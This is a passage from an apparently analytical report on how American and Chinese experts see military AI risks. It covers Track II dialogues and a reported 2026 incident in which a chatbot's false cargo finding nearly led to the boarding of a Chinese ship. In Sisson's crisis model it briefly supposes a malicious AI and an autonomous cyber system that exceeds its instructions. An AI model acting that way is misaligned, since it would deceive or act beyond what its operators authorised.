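*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of written policy. In April 2024, the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They read the documents in the original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two researchers then independently judged how closely the two countries' passages agreed on each topic, and settled disagreements by discussion.

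They found strong overlap on two risks, poor reliability and limited transparency for users. Overlap was moderate on bias, unexplainable models, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and lack of robustness (the inability to cope with unusual conditions), and weak on privacy. Among governance methods, overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on bringing together companies, officials and outside experts, moderate on testing models, and weak on risk assessments, liability and disclosure of information. The two countries thus seem to agree that leaving users uninformed is risky, but agree much less on disclosure as a remedy.

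The study has two weaknesses as a comparison of governments. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, so some of the differences could be between officials and businesses rather than between the two countries. The categories also measure whether the two sides describe a risk in similar ways, not how much either worries about it.

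The documents are largely civilian, so the study is only indirect evidence of military views. Transparency in these documents mainly concerns what users know about a chatbot or a recommendation system, which is very different from telling a rival how a missile picks its target. Reliability applies more readily to military use, since a commander and a bank both want software that works as expected. But an enemy will try to create the conditions in which military software fails, so robustness matters at least as much to armed forces. Siddiqui and colleagues found only moderate overlap on robustness and were unsure whether Chinese sources defined the word the same way.

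### Seven risks side by side

The comparison of military views has to draw on official documents, journals, surveys and some expert writing. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* describes a hypothetical Chinese AI-enabled warning system that wrongly reports an American attack and causes China to strike. Chinese scholars fear that AI could lead the United States to strike first. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on American military AI and strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that AI in American weapons could make a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely. They recommend that China build up its own intelligentized forces while seeking rules and cooperation with Washington.

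In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) agrees with an American colleague that the two countries have a special responsibility to stop military AI from harming civilians. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's centre, so this one essay is weak evidence of the PLA's views.

In the table, strength means how well the evidence supports a comparison between the two sides, not how dangerous the risk is.

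| Risk | American emphasis | Chinese emphasis | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable systems | Faults that testing should find before and after fielding | Too little combat data; weak sensors and standards | Pentagon directive and audits; Chinese journals; civilian document study | Fairly strong that both worry; weak on how much |
| Faster escalation | Misread or accidental actions, raised mostly by outside experts | Miscalculation between states; too little time to respond to American attacks | Chinese diplomatic papers and journals; American expert writing | Moderate |
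| Nuclear command | False alarms from Chinese warning systems | American AI that could find or pre-empt China's forces | Expert articles on both sides | Moderate |
| Loss of human control | Weapons acting outside the commander's intent | Weapons that nobody can stop | Parallel glossaries; official texts | Moderate |
| Civilian harm | Unintended engagements; large effect on officers' trust | Compliance with the law of war; few details in journals | Officer survey and directive against diplomatic papers and an essay | Weak |
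| Falling behind | Delay ranked above imperfect alignment | Need to catch up with an American lead | Pentagon strategy; Chinese journals | Fairly strong |
| Loss of political control | Companies restricting models that troops depend on | Threats to party rule | American memorandum; Chinese civilian standards; inference about the PLA | Weak |

### Substance, priority and vocabulary

Negotiators could test whether a difference is one of vocabulary by describing an event without the disputed words and asking both sides whether it worries them. The drone that hits a ferry would probably worry engineers in both countries, whether they called it a safety failure, an *anquan* failure or a loss of control. By this test, most of the differences over reliability and trustworthiness, and part of the difference over loss of control, are differences of vocabulary that better definitions would help with.

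Governments can still have reasons to prefer their own words. Dong, who helped write the Chinese glossary, argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (2025) that countries and companies compete to define AI's risks in ways that suit them. One of Dong's examples is that the United States talks about extreme dangers from the most advanced models, which makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. Another is China's description of AI safety as a "global public good."

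The two sides differ most clearly in the priority they give to escalation. Chinese diplomats put it first, while the Pentagon's directive is about weapons that hit the wrong target. But this difference depends on who is writing. The American experts in the dialogue defined an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" as, among other things, one in which governments cannot tell which of their own actions will escalate it or whether the other side escalated deliberately. Chinese diplomats could accept most of that definition. Engineers in both countries write mostly about faults, so diplomats and engineers in the same country may differ as much as the two countries do.

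The two sides may also differ in how much priority they give to civilian harm, but without a survey of PLA officers the evidence is too uneven to tell. They differ little on the risk of falling behind, since each treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry.

The two sides disagree in substance over nuclear forces. China wants to hide its missiles and the United States wants to be able to find them, so agreeing on definitions would not resolve the dispute. Both want to avoid false alarms, and President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but neither makes China's missiles harder to find.

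The difference over human control is harder to classify as one of substance or wording. Much of it may be about wording, even though the definitions diverge so much that it looks substantive. Supervised drones can count as controlled under texts that each side already uses, and neither side's definitions clearly forbid drones that keep operating after losing contact. Both militaries may want to keep their options open.

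The two sides probably also differ in substance on political control, since the United States has no equivalent of a ruling party that commands the army. The evidence for how this affects military AI is mostly indirect. Chinese regulators treat political content as a risk in their standards for chatbots, but targeting systems do not generate such content. A case in which the PLA rejected a reliable system because it gave junior officers too much freedom would be better evidence, but no such case is public.

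## What failures in fielded systems have shown

Failures in use show how well officers and officials have predicted what would go wrong with military AI. The most relevant publicly known failure involves both countries. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

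### The Chinese ship

The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, according to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a summary of CNN's story by the Israeli news site Ynet. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as material linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

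CNN's story treats this as a hallucination, a believable but false statement by an AI model. Several mistakes could fit that description. The model may have invented a fact that appeared in none of its sources, in which case asking for the source would have exposed the error. It may have misread a real entry in the manifest, such as a metal or a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses, and only someone who knows nuclear equipment would have noticed. Or it may have relied on a misleading intercept, as a person could have. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

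The analyst was the first person who could have caught the mistake. That would probably have meant going back to the manifest and the intercepts, the work a chatbot is supposed to save. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. The experiment with West Point cadets suggests that some wrong answers will get past even careful users.

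The analyst then used AI again, to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. The formatting added no evidence, but it made the claim look like ordinary analysis. An officer might have asked where a pasted chatbot answer came from, but readers had much less reason to ask about the finished report, and they treated it as regular intelligence. American officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

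The report circulated across the military, and commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Officials looked at the evidence more closely only shortly before the operation was due to start, and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

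It is unclear what prompted the closer look. If American procedures require someone to re-examine the evidence before troops board a foreign ship, the last safeguard worked, though very late. If one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome was largely luck, and the next false report might not be caught. There was a person in the loop at every stage, including an analyst, the report's readers and the commanders who planned the boarding. But human control prevented the mistake only when somebody went back to the evidence.

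### How much of the account is certain

CNN relied on anonymous sources. Four of them said that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described a plan for an armed boarding, and only the other two said that aircraft were in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*.

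CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A public chatbot could not have searched secret databases by itself, so a model on a government network seems more likely, unless the analyst copied secret material into a public chatbot. The distinction may matter little for accuracy, since a former senior American official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* calls the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

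The tool involved may have been GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, although The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that nobody has confirmed this. More than 1.3 million personnel used the platform in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. At that scale, one serious error per 100,000 answers would mean hundreds of serious errors.

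The many articles that followed all retell CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it. They also introduce discrepancies. According to TechRadar's headline, the US Army nearly boarded a ship carrying nuclear arms, but CNN's sources described a special operations report about components. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with discovering the use of AI, while other accounts credit officials. Anyone compiling a list of AI incidents from such articles would need to trace each detail to its source.

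The claim that it "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and the incident caused lasting anger in China but no fighting. The 2026 case was more dangerous because American forces were already at war in the region and were preparing to board by force. A boarding would very probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but whether it led to shooting would have depended on how the crew, any Chinese warships nearby and both governments reacted.

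As of early December, neither government appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the episode, and no official inquiry appears to be public. The story broke six days before President Xi was due in Washington, so both governments had a reason to avoid a quarrel over it.

### How Chinese commentators reacted

The next morning, Beijing time, the Chinese-language edition of the state-run Global Times (环球时报) published *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), which retells CNN's account and then reports a more sceptical view from Chinese social media. Some users thought the Americans were blaming AI for an old weakness in their intelligence work. They pointed to the false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and to the bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan.

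These users have a point, since American intelligence was wrong about the *Yinhe*'s Chinese cargo bound for Iran decades before chatbots existed. But one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." AI probably made the 2026 mistake easier and faster to make, since one analyst could combine several kinds of intelligence and produce a finished report without a colleague's help.

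In the English-language Global Times, Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who argues that China and the US need ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises. He thinks they could do this without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources.

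Neither man speaks for the PLA or the government. Asked about AI governance on 22 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave China's general position that countries should develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit (Global Times, *Chinese FM responds to questions on AI governance, China-US trade consultations*). Feng does not consider in his article whether Chinese analysts could make the same mistake. Chinese experts may find American failures useful partly because they can use them to discuss the risk in public without criticising their own forces.

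### Whether either side had foreseen it

Both sides had already identified the main factors in the failure. The American-sponsored Political Declaration mentions automation bias and covers decision-support systems. Chinese authors had written that poor data could produce false assessments.

The formatting step is harder to find in earlier writing. The texts discussed so far warn that people may trust a machine's answer too much. This automation bias usually means deferring to software that the user can see. Here, the analyst's second use of AI, for formatting, hid the first, so the commanders may not have known that they were trusting a machine. This is a new way for a known risk to arise. To reduce it, reports could carry a label showing which findings came from a model and whether a person had checked them against the original sources.

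The boarding would not have counted as an unintended engagement under Directive 3000.09, because troops would have boarded the ship their commanders had chosen. Chinese diplomats' warnings about miscalculation fit the case better, but they are too general to have helped the analyst.

### AI-supported targeting in Iran

American commanders relied heavily on AI to choose targets in the same war. Hegseth promised that the military was using "every tool of AI" against Iran, according to The New Republic. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that AI had greatly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. He thought the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would have been almost impossible to carry out in the same way without AI. Jones was judging as an outside expert, without inside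 knowledge of the operation.

The Debrief, an online magazine, reports that a sworn statement in a lawsuit linked a model from Elon Musk's company xAI to the launch of as many as 2,000 munitions during the war. The model's role could have been anything from choosing targets to scheduling aircraft, and these uses carry very different risks.

Speed alone does not prove that the checks were poor. Having two people spend half an hour each on every one of the roughly 340 daily targets would take 340 working hours a day, or about 30 people on 12-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage. There is no public information on whether American commanders assigned enough reviewers, or whether the reviewers saw the original evidence or only the software's summary of it.

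Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites one of CNN's sources, who worried that the use of AI in targeting was "ramping up" without real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. To show that AI caused a particular wrong strike, an investigator would need to know who or what proposed the target, how old the data was, what the reviewer saw and what was actually there, none of which can be learned from the total number of targets.

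Experts in both countries had foreseen that faster targeting would leave people less time to think. A fault in the tools that Transportation Command's staff built during the war would have been harder to foresee. No such fault is publicly known, but if one of these tools passed bad data to Maven, the cause might have been the connection between two programs that each worked well alone.

### Older failures in air defence

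Three accidents that predate current AI are much better documented, because official investigators published their findings. None involved a trained model, but the crews had to decide quickly whether to believe a computer.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air and missile defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Britain's military inquiry found that Patriot's software had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and the jet's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they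 had waited.

About ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that conditions were unusual for a system designed to face heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, more than four for each missile it engaged.

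The same arithmetic applies to the Chinese ship. Very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. Suppose that one in 100,000 does, and that a chatbot wrongly flags only one harmless ship in every thousand. It would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real shipment. These rates are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem. That rarity also makes a remedy practical, because analysts would need to recheck only the few ships that the chatbot flags.

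Engineers already knew that identification equipment could fail and that software could misclassify an aircraft. Use in the field revealed how these problems could combine, with broad classification criteria, a friendly jet that could not identify itself, few enemies in the sky and a crew that had learned to fire quickly. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued nine years later, listed human error and confusing interfaces among the causes of unintended engagements.

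The Patriot crew would have done better to doubt their computer, but an earlier accident shows the danger of misreading a system that is working correctly. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. Navy investigators concluded that the crew, under stress, had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected.

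### Learning from the other side's operations

The PLA has not fought a recent war, so it depends on other countries for evidence about AI in combat. American operations and the war in Ukraine are obvious sources. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, commented on AI-directed strikes in September 2026, which shows that senior officials in Beijing are aware of the subject. But Chen runs a civilian intelligence and security service, so his remarks are weak evidence of what PLA commanders have concluded.

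Chinese companies also watch American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a firm, Jing'an, that claims to have used ship and flight data to track more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft around the start of February, and to have recorded more than 100,000 military-related movements within a few days. The firm has an interest in making its product sound impressive. American officials and former analysts doubt that such firms can break into the communications of stealth aircraft, but they still find the firms' growth worrying.

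Even if that claim is true, it should cause some concern, because nobody can carefully check 100,000 movements by hand in a few days. A customer would have to rely on software to pick out the important ones. A false report that American bombers were heading for China could then start much as the false report about the Chinese ship did, with a program combining fragments of data and a hurried analyst passing on the result.

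Outside observers of a war also tend to learn more about its successes than its failures. A Chinese officer can see that the Americans struck thousands of targets and killed Iran's leader, but not the proposed strikes that reviewers rejected, the tools that staff abandoned or most of the mistakes. The officer would naturally conclude that the PLA needs to move faster. The Iran war may also have deepened the fear, already held by some Chinese experts, of having too little time to respond to an American attack. Reports like CNN's partly correct this impression by showing the PLA that speed has drawbacks.

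American officers have less to learn from in return. They can read PLA journals, watch exercises and study purchase requests, which reveal what the PLA wants and some of what it worries about. These sources contain little about what happens when Chinese troops use AI under pressure, and the PLA may not know much about that either. Exercises could reveal some failures, but American observers would have to recognise them from a distance.

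### Why American failures are easier to see

The ship episode became public because people inside the American system talked to reporters, who were able to publish what they learned. Failures also come out through the Government Accountability Office, which questions Pentagon officials, and through courts, which require sworn evidence. The statement about xAI emerged from a lawsuit that concerned possible violations of the Clean Air Act and was unrelated to military AI. Congress can also learn of a problem before the public does. On the day of CNN's report, Politico revealed that parts of an F-35 fighter had gone to Hong Kong by mistake, and Ynet notes that officials had been briefing congressional staff about it since June.

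Even so, Americans see only part of their own military's record. CNN's story came from leaks, months after the event. One of its sources said the hallucination was not an isolated case, but no comparable detail about the other cases has emerged. The Pentagon confirmed a problem with the F-35 parts, which suggests that it chose not to discuss the ship, though officials may have had less to say about an anonymous account of a secret operation.

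Outsiders have far fewer ways to learn about PLA failures. Chinese reporters cannot publish an exposé based on leaks from a military headquarters, and the National People's Congress does not hold hostile public hearings about the armed forces. Some physical accidents become visible anyway. In September 2024, after satellite images had shown cranes gathered at a pier in Wuhan, American officials said that a new Chinese nuclear-powered submarine had sunk there earlier that year. But if a chatbot had led a PLA analyst to write the same kind of false report about an American cargo ship, and a superior had cancelled the boarding in time, satellite images would probably have shown nothing unusual.

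A lack of public reports of AI failures in the PLA is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose each military had ten serious AI failures in a year, and each failure had a 30 percent chance of becoming public in the United States but only a 2 percent chance in China. These rates are guesses, and only the large gap between them matters. Outsiders would expect to hear about three of the American failures, and the chance of hearing about none would be about 3 percent. The chance of hearing about none of the Chinese failures would be roughly 82 percent, compared with 100 percent if the PLA had no failures at all. A year without reports would therefore be much stronger evidence of a safe year in the United States than in China.

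The PLA may really have had fewer failures, because it has used AI less in combat. A military that doesn't use chatbots to identify nuclear cargo, for example, won't board a ship because a chatbot got the cargo wrong. But fewer failures would not make the PLA's systems safer per use, and inexperience could leave faults undiscovered until a crisis over Taiwan, when they would do the most harm. Counting known incidents would be a poor way to compare the two militaries, because the American total reflects heavy use and a fairly open press as well as bad software.

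Secrecy may also limit what Chinese leaders know. Bresnick noted that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, and officers who fear blame have a reason to hide failures from their superiors as well as from foreigners. Some Chinese commanders may have read more about the false report on the Chinese ship than about mistakes by their own software. American officers hide mistakes too, but their superiors may still learn of them from auditors, courts or news outlets such as CNN.

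## What unofficial US-China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese experts have met regularly since October 2019 to discuss how military AI could go wrong. Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS organise the talks, a Track II dialogue that had completed 14 rounds by June 2026. The participants have no authority to speak for either military, but they have spent years on a subject that their governments have rarely discussed, so their record is a good test of whether dialogue can identify risks that neither side had listed.

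### How the meetings work

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that he and his colleagues had worried around 2018 that each country would build up its AI without knowing what the other intended. They chose to begin with two countries because they thought nuclear norms had started between the superpowers and spread from there. Brookings says two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have supported the meetings.

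The American participants have included Kahl, who was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy; Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution; and R. David Edelman, a technology researcher at MIT who used to work in government. Xiao Qian said CISS draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, though not all attend every round. Some of the people who wrote the Chinese glossary have connections to the PLA. But when a journalist asked the webinar's panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military.

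The teams published nothing about the talks for the first few years. Meserole thought the talks benefited from this privacy and from the dinners and conversations between sessions. He especially valued early memos in which each team wrote down how it thought AI could fail. If Americans believe the Chinese do not understand AI's faults and will field it anyway, they have a reason to cut corners on safety themselves, and the Chinese can reason the same way about Americans. A memo showing that the other side knows about the faults weakens this argument but can't remove it, because the experts who write the memos do not decide what the Pentagon or the PLA puts into service.

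The teams also play through imaginary crises. They started with short written cases about accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation and eventually nuclear use. Later they played wargames in person, with Americans and Chinese on the same team. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that players could not tell which country had made the mistake. This probably made the subject easier to discuss, but it also limits what the teams can learn from the games, because an officer in a real crisis will usually have a suspect in mind and may be much less patient.

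The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between their choices showed where each saw the greatest dangers. Surveys have not provided a comparison like this. However, Schneider did not describe the differences, and the teams do not appear to have published them.

Participants at the webinar did disagree about whether AI would soon match human abilities across the board. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, thought the Chinese participants were more doubtful of this than the Americans. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber policy, said current methods would not achieve it, while Xiao said experts in China were divided. Schneider thought the important question was when leaders would believe a system was good enough to make strategic decisions. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to believe this at different times, each government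 could misjudge how much of the other's behaviour came from a machine.

Other unofficial talks have left less of a public record on military AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Chinese team, mentions that CISS also holds dialogues on AI and international security with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Switzerland. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also mentions the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but those meetings of scientists mainly cover the most advanced general-purpose models rather than weapons.

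### What influence can be shown

The participants' best claim to influence concerns nuclear weapons. By spring 2024 the two teams had agreed that people must make the final decision to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November. Kahl said at the webinar that the teams were proud of this. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further and attributed the presidents' agreement to the glossaries.

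The order of events fits these claims but is weak evidence for them. The US government had already called for human control over nuclear decisions in February 2023, in the first version of its Political Declaration, so American officials did not need the dialogue to give them the idea. The talks may have mattered more in Beijing, because CISS does research for China's Foreign Ministry, which gives CISS experts a way to pass on what they hear. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

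This kind of influence is hard to trace because officials want it to be. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman says unofficial talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of their own. An official who borrows an idea from an unofficial study has little reason to say so.

Hass's remarks in the same podcast suggest that the influence had limits. He called the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic", because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times, partly to help prepare the way for official talks. Either the officials made little use of what the experts had learned, or understanding each other's terms did little to help them set an agenda. Hass was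 criticising the officials' preparation rather than the unofficial dialogue, and he gives only an American account.

### Sisson's model of a crisis

The dialogue's most systematic attempt to sort the risks is a model by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings. It appeared in late 2025 in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, with replies from Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS.

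Sisson defines an "AI-powered military crisis" as a four-phase interaction between states. In the initiation phase, an AI-enabled system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, whether or not it realises this. The action phase is what other states see the system do. The effect phase is the resulting harm to civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. In the response phase, the injured state may try to limit the damage, fight the forces it holds responsible or retaliate.

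Sisson's main worry about escalation is that each AI-enabled response creates another chance for a system to fail or provoke. Suppose a solar storm distorts the data reaching an armed drone, and the drone fires on a patrol boat and kills several sailors. The sailors' country then sends its own drones after the ship that launched it. If one of these drones mistakes a ferry for the ship, the response starts another crisis.

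She lists three kinds of technical failure that could start the process. The AI model may make an error that people can identify. It may make an error they cannot identify, because nobody can see how the model works or because the AI is malicious. Or something in nature, including in space, may distort a signal.

She also lists four kinds of government use, based on two distinctions. The first is whether a government disrupts how something functions, for example by corrupting data or flooding a system with it, or destroys its function with a weapon or a cyberattack. The second is whether the use is deliberate, or is accidental or unauthorized.

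Governments cannot deal with every cause at once, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. The usual way is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness. But she concedes that nobody has an accepted method of estimating the probabilities, and the ranking can depend entirely on a guess. Suppose a false alarm in a nuclear warning system would lead to a million deaths, while a drone swarm's mistaken attack would kill 100 people. If the swarm has a one-in-two chance of making this mistake in a given year, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. For the false alarm, it is 100 deaths a year if the annual probability is one in 10,000, but only 10 if it is one in 100,000. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so nobody can say whether the false alarm should rank above the swarm.

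Another way is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could start a crisis. Sisson points out that nobody can foresee them all. The count also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided, since a jammed drone near Taiwan and a jammed drone in the South China Sea could be one scenario or two. Her remaining method is to rank technologies by how soon they will be ready for military use, which requires making forecasts and keeping them up to date.

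Governments could combine any of these methods with an estimate of how badly civilians would suffer. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than another. She argues that the two countries need to agree on a method before they can agree on which dangers to address.

### The replies

Kahl welcomes the framework but doubts that the two countries could verify many limits on military AI, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a drone uses it. He therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking even without verification. One is a joint taxonomy of incidents, an agreed list of kinds of failure that the two sides would sort by Sisson's three methods. Another is an exchange of TEVV principles, which would cover how each side documents its tests but not its code. Under a third, each country would notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous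 systems, then share what it had learned about safety.

Exchanging testing principles could spread useful practices. For example, some Chinese authors have recommended testing drones alone and then as part of a swarm, and a military could explain that procedure without revealing how its swarm attacks. But principles don't show whether a military follows them. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office by half, and an American paper on testing would look much the same after the cut as before it.

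Kahl also wants both governments to promise never to use AI to fake or manipulate messages on official channels, and to agree on ways to verify that a voice or text is authentic. This is one of the more original ideas in the collection. A forged hotline call could start the kind of crisis the hotline exists to prevent. He further proposes requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters such as air intercepts.

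Sun focuses more on recording the errors themselves. He suggests a log that classifies failures by their nature and impact. For errors that nobody can explain, he proposes regular reports on cases where a system's decision differed greatly from what people expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Engineers could then start to distinguish errors caused by the model's own limits from those with outside causes.

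Sun thinks that ranking risks by probability times seriousness cannot yet work, because there is too little data on real failures of military AI to calculate probabilities. Simulated scenarios also leave things out. He considers ranking by maturity the most practical method, but it could overlook an immature technology that suddenly comes into use. The tools that US Transportation Command's staff improvised during the Iran war are a good example. Sun would concentrate on systems close to deployment while monitoring the rest.

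The Chinese ship case seems to weaken Sun's advice on human control. He would keep a person in or on the loop for nuclear command and lethal targeting, but thinks some intelligence and logistics systems could gradually operate without one because they do not directly trigger lethal force. In the ship case, a false report from intelligence work nearly led to a boarding. Sun does require that such systems be reliable and that people can trace what they did. He also warns that in many supposedly supervised systems, people only give formal approval.

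Xiao describes the competition over AI as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She writes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward". She proposes that each country say which subjects are too sensitive to discuss, and that the two then start with safer ones, such as general safety principles. She does not expect trust to come before any talks, since she thinks an academic discussion of how to rank risks could help.

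Edelman disagrees, saying in the Brookings podcast that the dialogue has always depended on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The dialogue began when trust was low and continued while relations got worse, which supports his view. But Xiao is probably right about proposals that would expose a weapon's faults, because a distrustful government would expect its rival to exploit those faults.

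Xiao's own position seems to have softened. In September 2026 she argued for cooperation despite distrust, although she still thought official talks needed a minimum of mutual confidence. She suggested that agencies in each country name emergency contacts for AI incidents. She also described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about advanced AI but only governments can manage a crisis. Because of this gap, an emergency contact who cannot quickly reach an engineer might have little to tell the other side.

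### The September 2026 proposals

Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Reuters described the proposals in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang does not oppose military AI, and had earlier urged China to build up its own intelligentized forces.

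Sisson proposed that only people should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang wanted to explicitly ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protection of energy, finance and healthcare, and for a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

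Sisson's rule would still let a person order such an attack. Kahl had earlier proposed a stricter rule, under which both countries would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems at all. It is also unclear how Sisson's rule would apply if a person started an operation and the software reached a target that person had not chosen. For example, an officer might approve a program that explores a telephone network, and the program might then enter a military network that carries nuclear orders.

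Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A call would come too late to stop a few seconds' exchange between two programs, but it might stop leaders from retaliating an hour later.

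The other side would have to answer the call. Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023, notes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response, which may take days.

Qi's design for an incident channel, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, may suit such a system better. He would use the channel only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, and leave blame for later. The two sides would exchange a short list of facts:

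- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident they were about who caused it
- signs that someone had faked it
- steps they had taken to contain it

Leaders could approve the blank form in advance so that an officer would not need permission for every word during a crisis, though Chinese leaders might still insist on approving each message.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them. Washington announced an incident channel later that month, but officials may not have taken the idea from Jiang. Kahl, Qi and Xiao had suggested something similar, and officials may have thought of it themselves. Some participants also wanted to move more slowly. In June, Sun advised the two countries to build on principles they had already accepted instead of rushing into substantive military talks, and called a complete ban on AI in nuclear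 command systems unrealistic.

### Where the Chinese ship case fits

The classification below is this report's own analysis. It applies Sisson's seven types of cause to the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship.

| Sisson's type of cause | Fit with the ship case |
|---|---|
| Identifiable error in the AI model | Good but incomplete: officials found that the chatbot was wrong, but people had passed on its answer unchecked |
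| Unidentifiable error in the AI model | Possible: nobody has publicly explained why the chatbot was wrong |
| Natural distortion of a signal | No evidence |
| Intentional disruption | Poor: a boarding would have stopped the ship on purpose, but because of a false belief |
| Intentional destruction | None |
| Accidental or unauthorised disruption | Poor: commanders prepared the operation deliberately |
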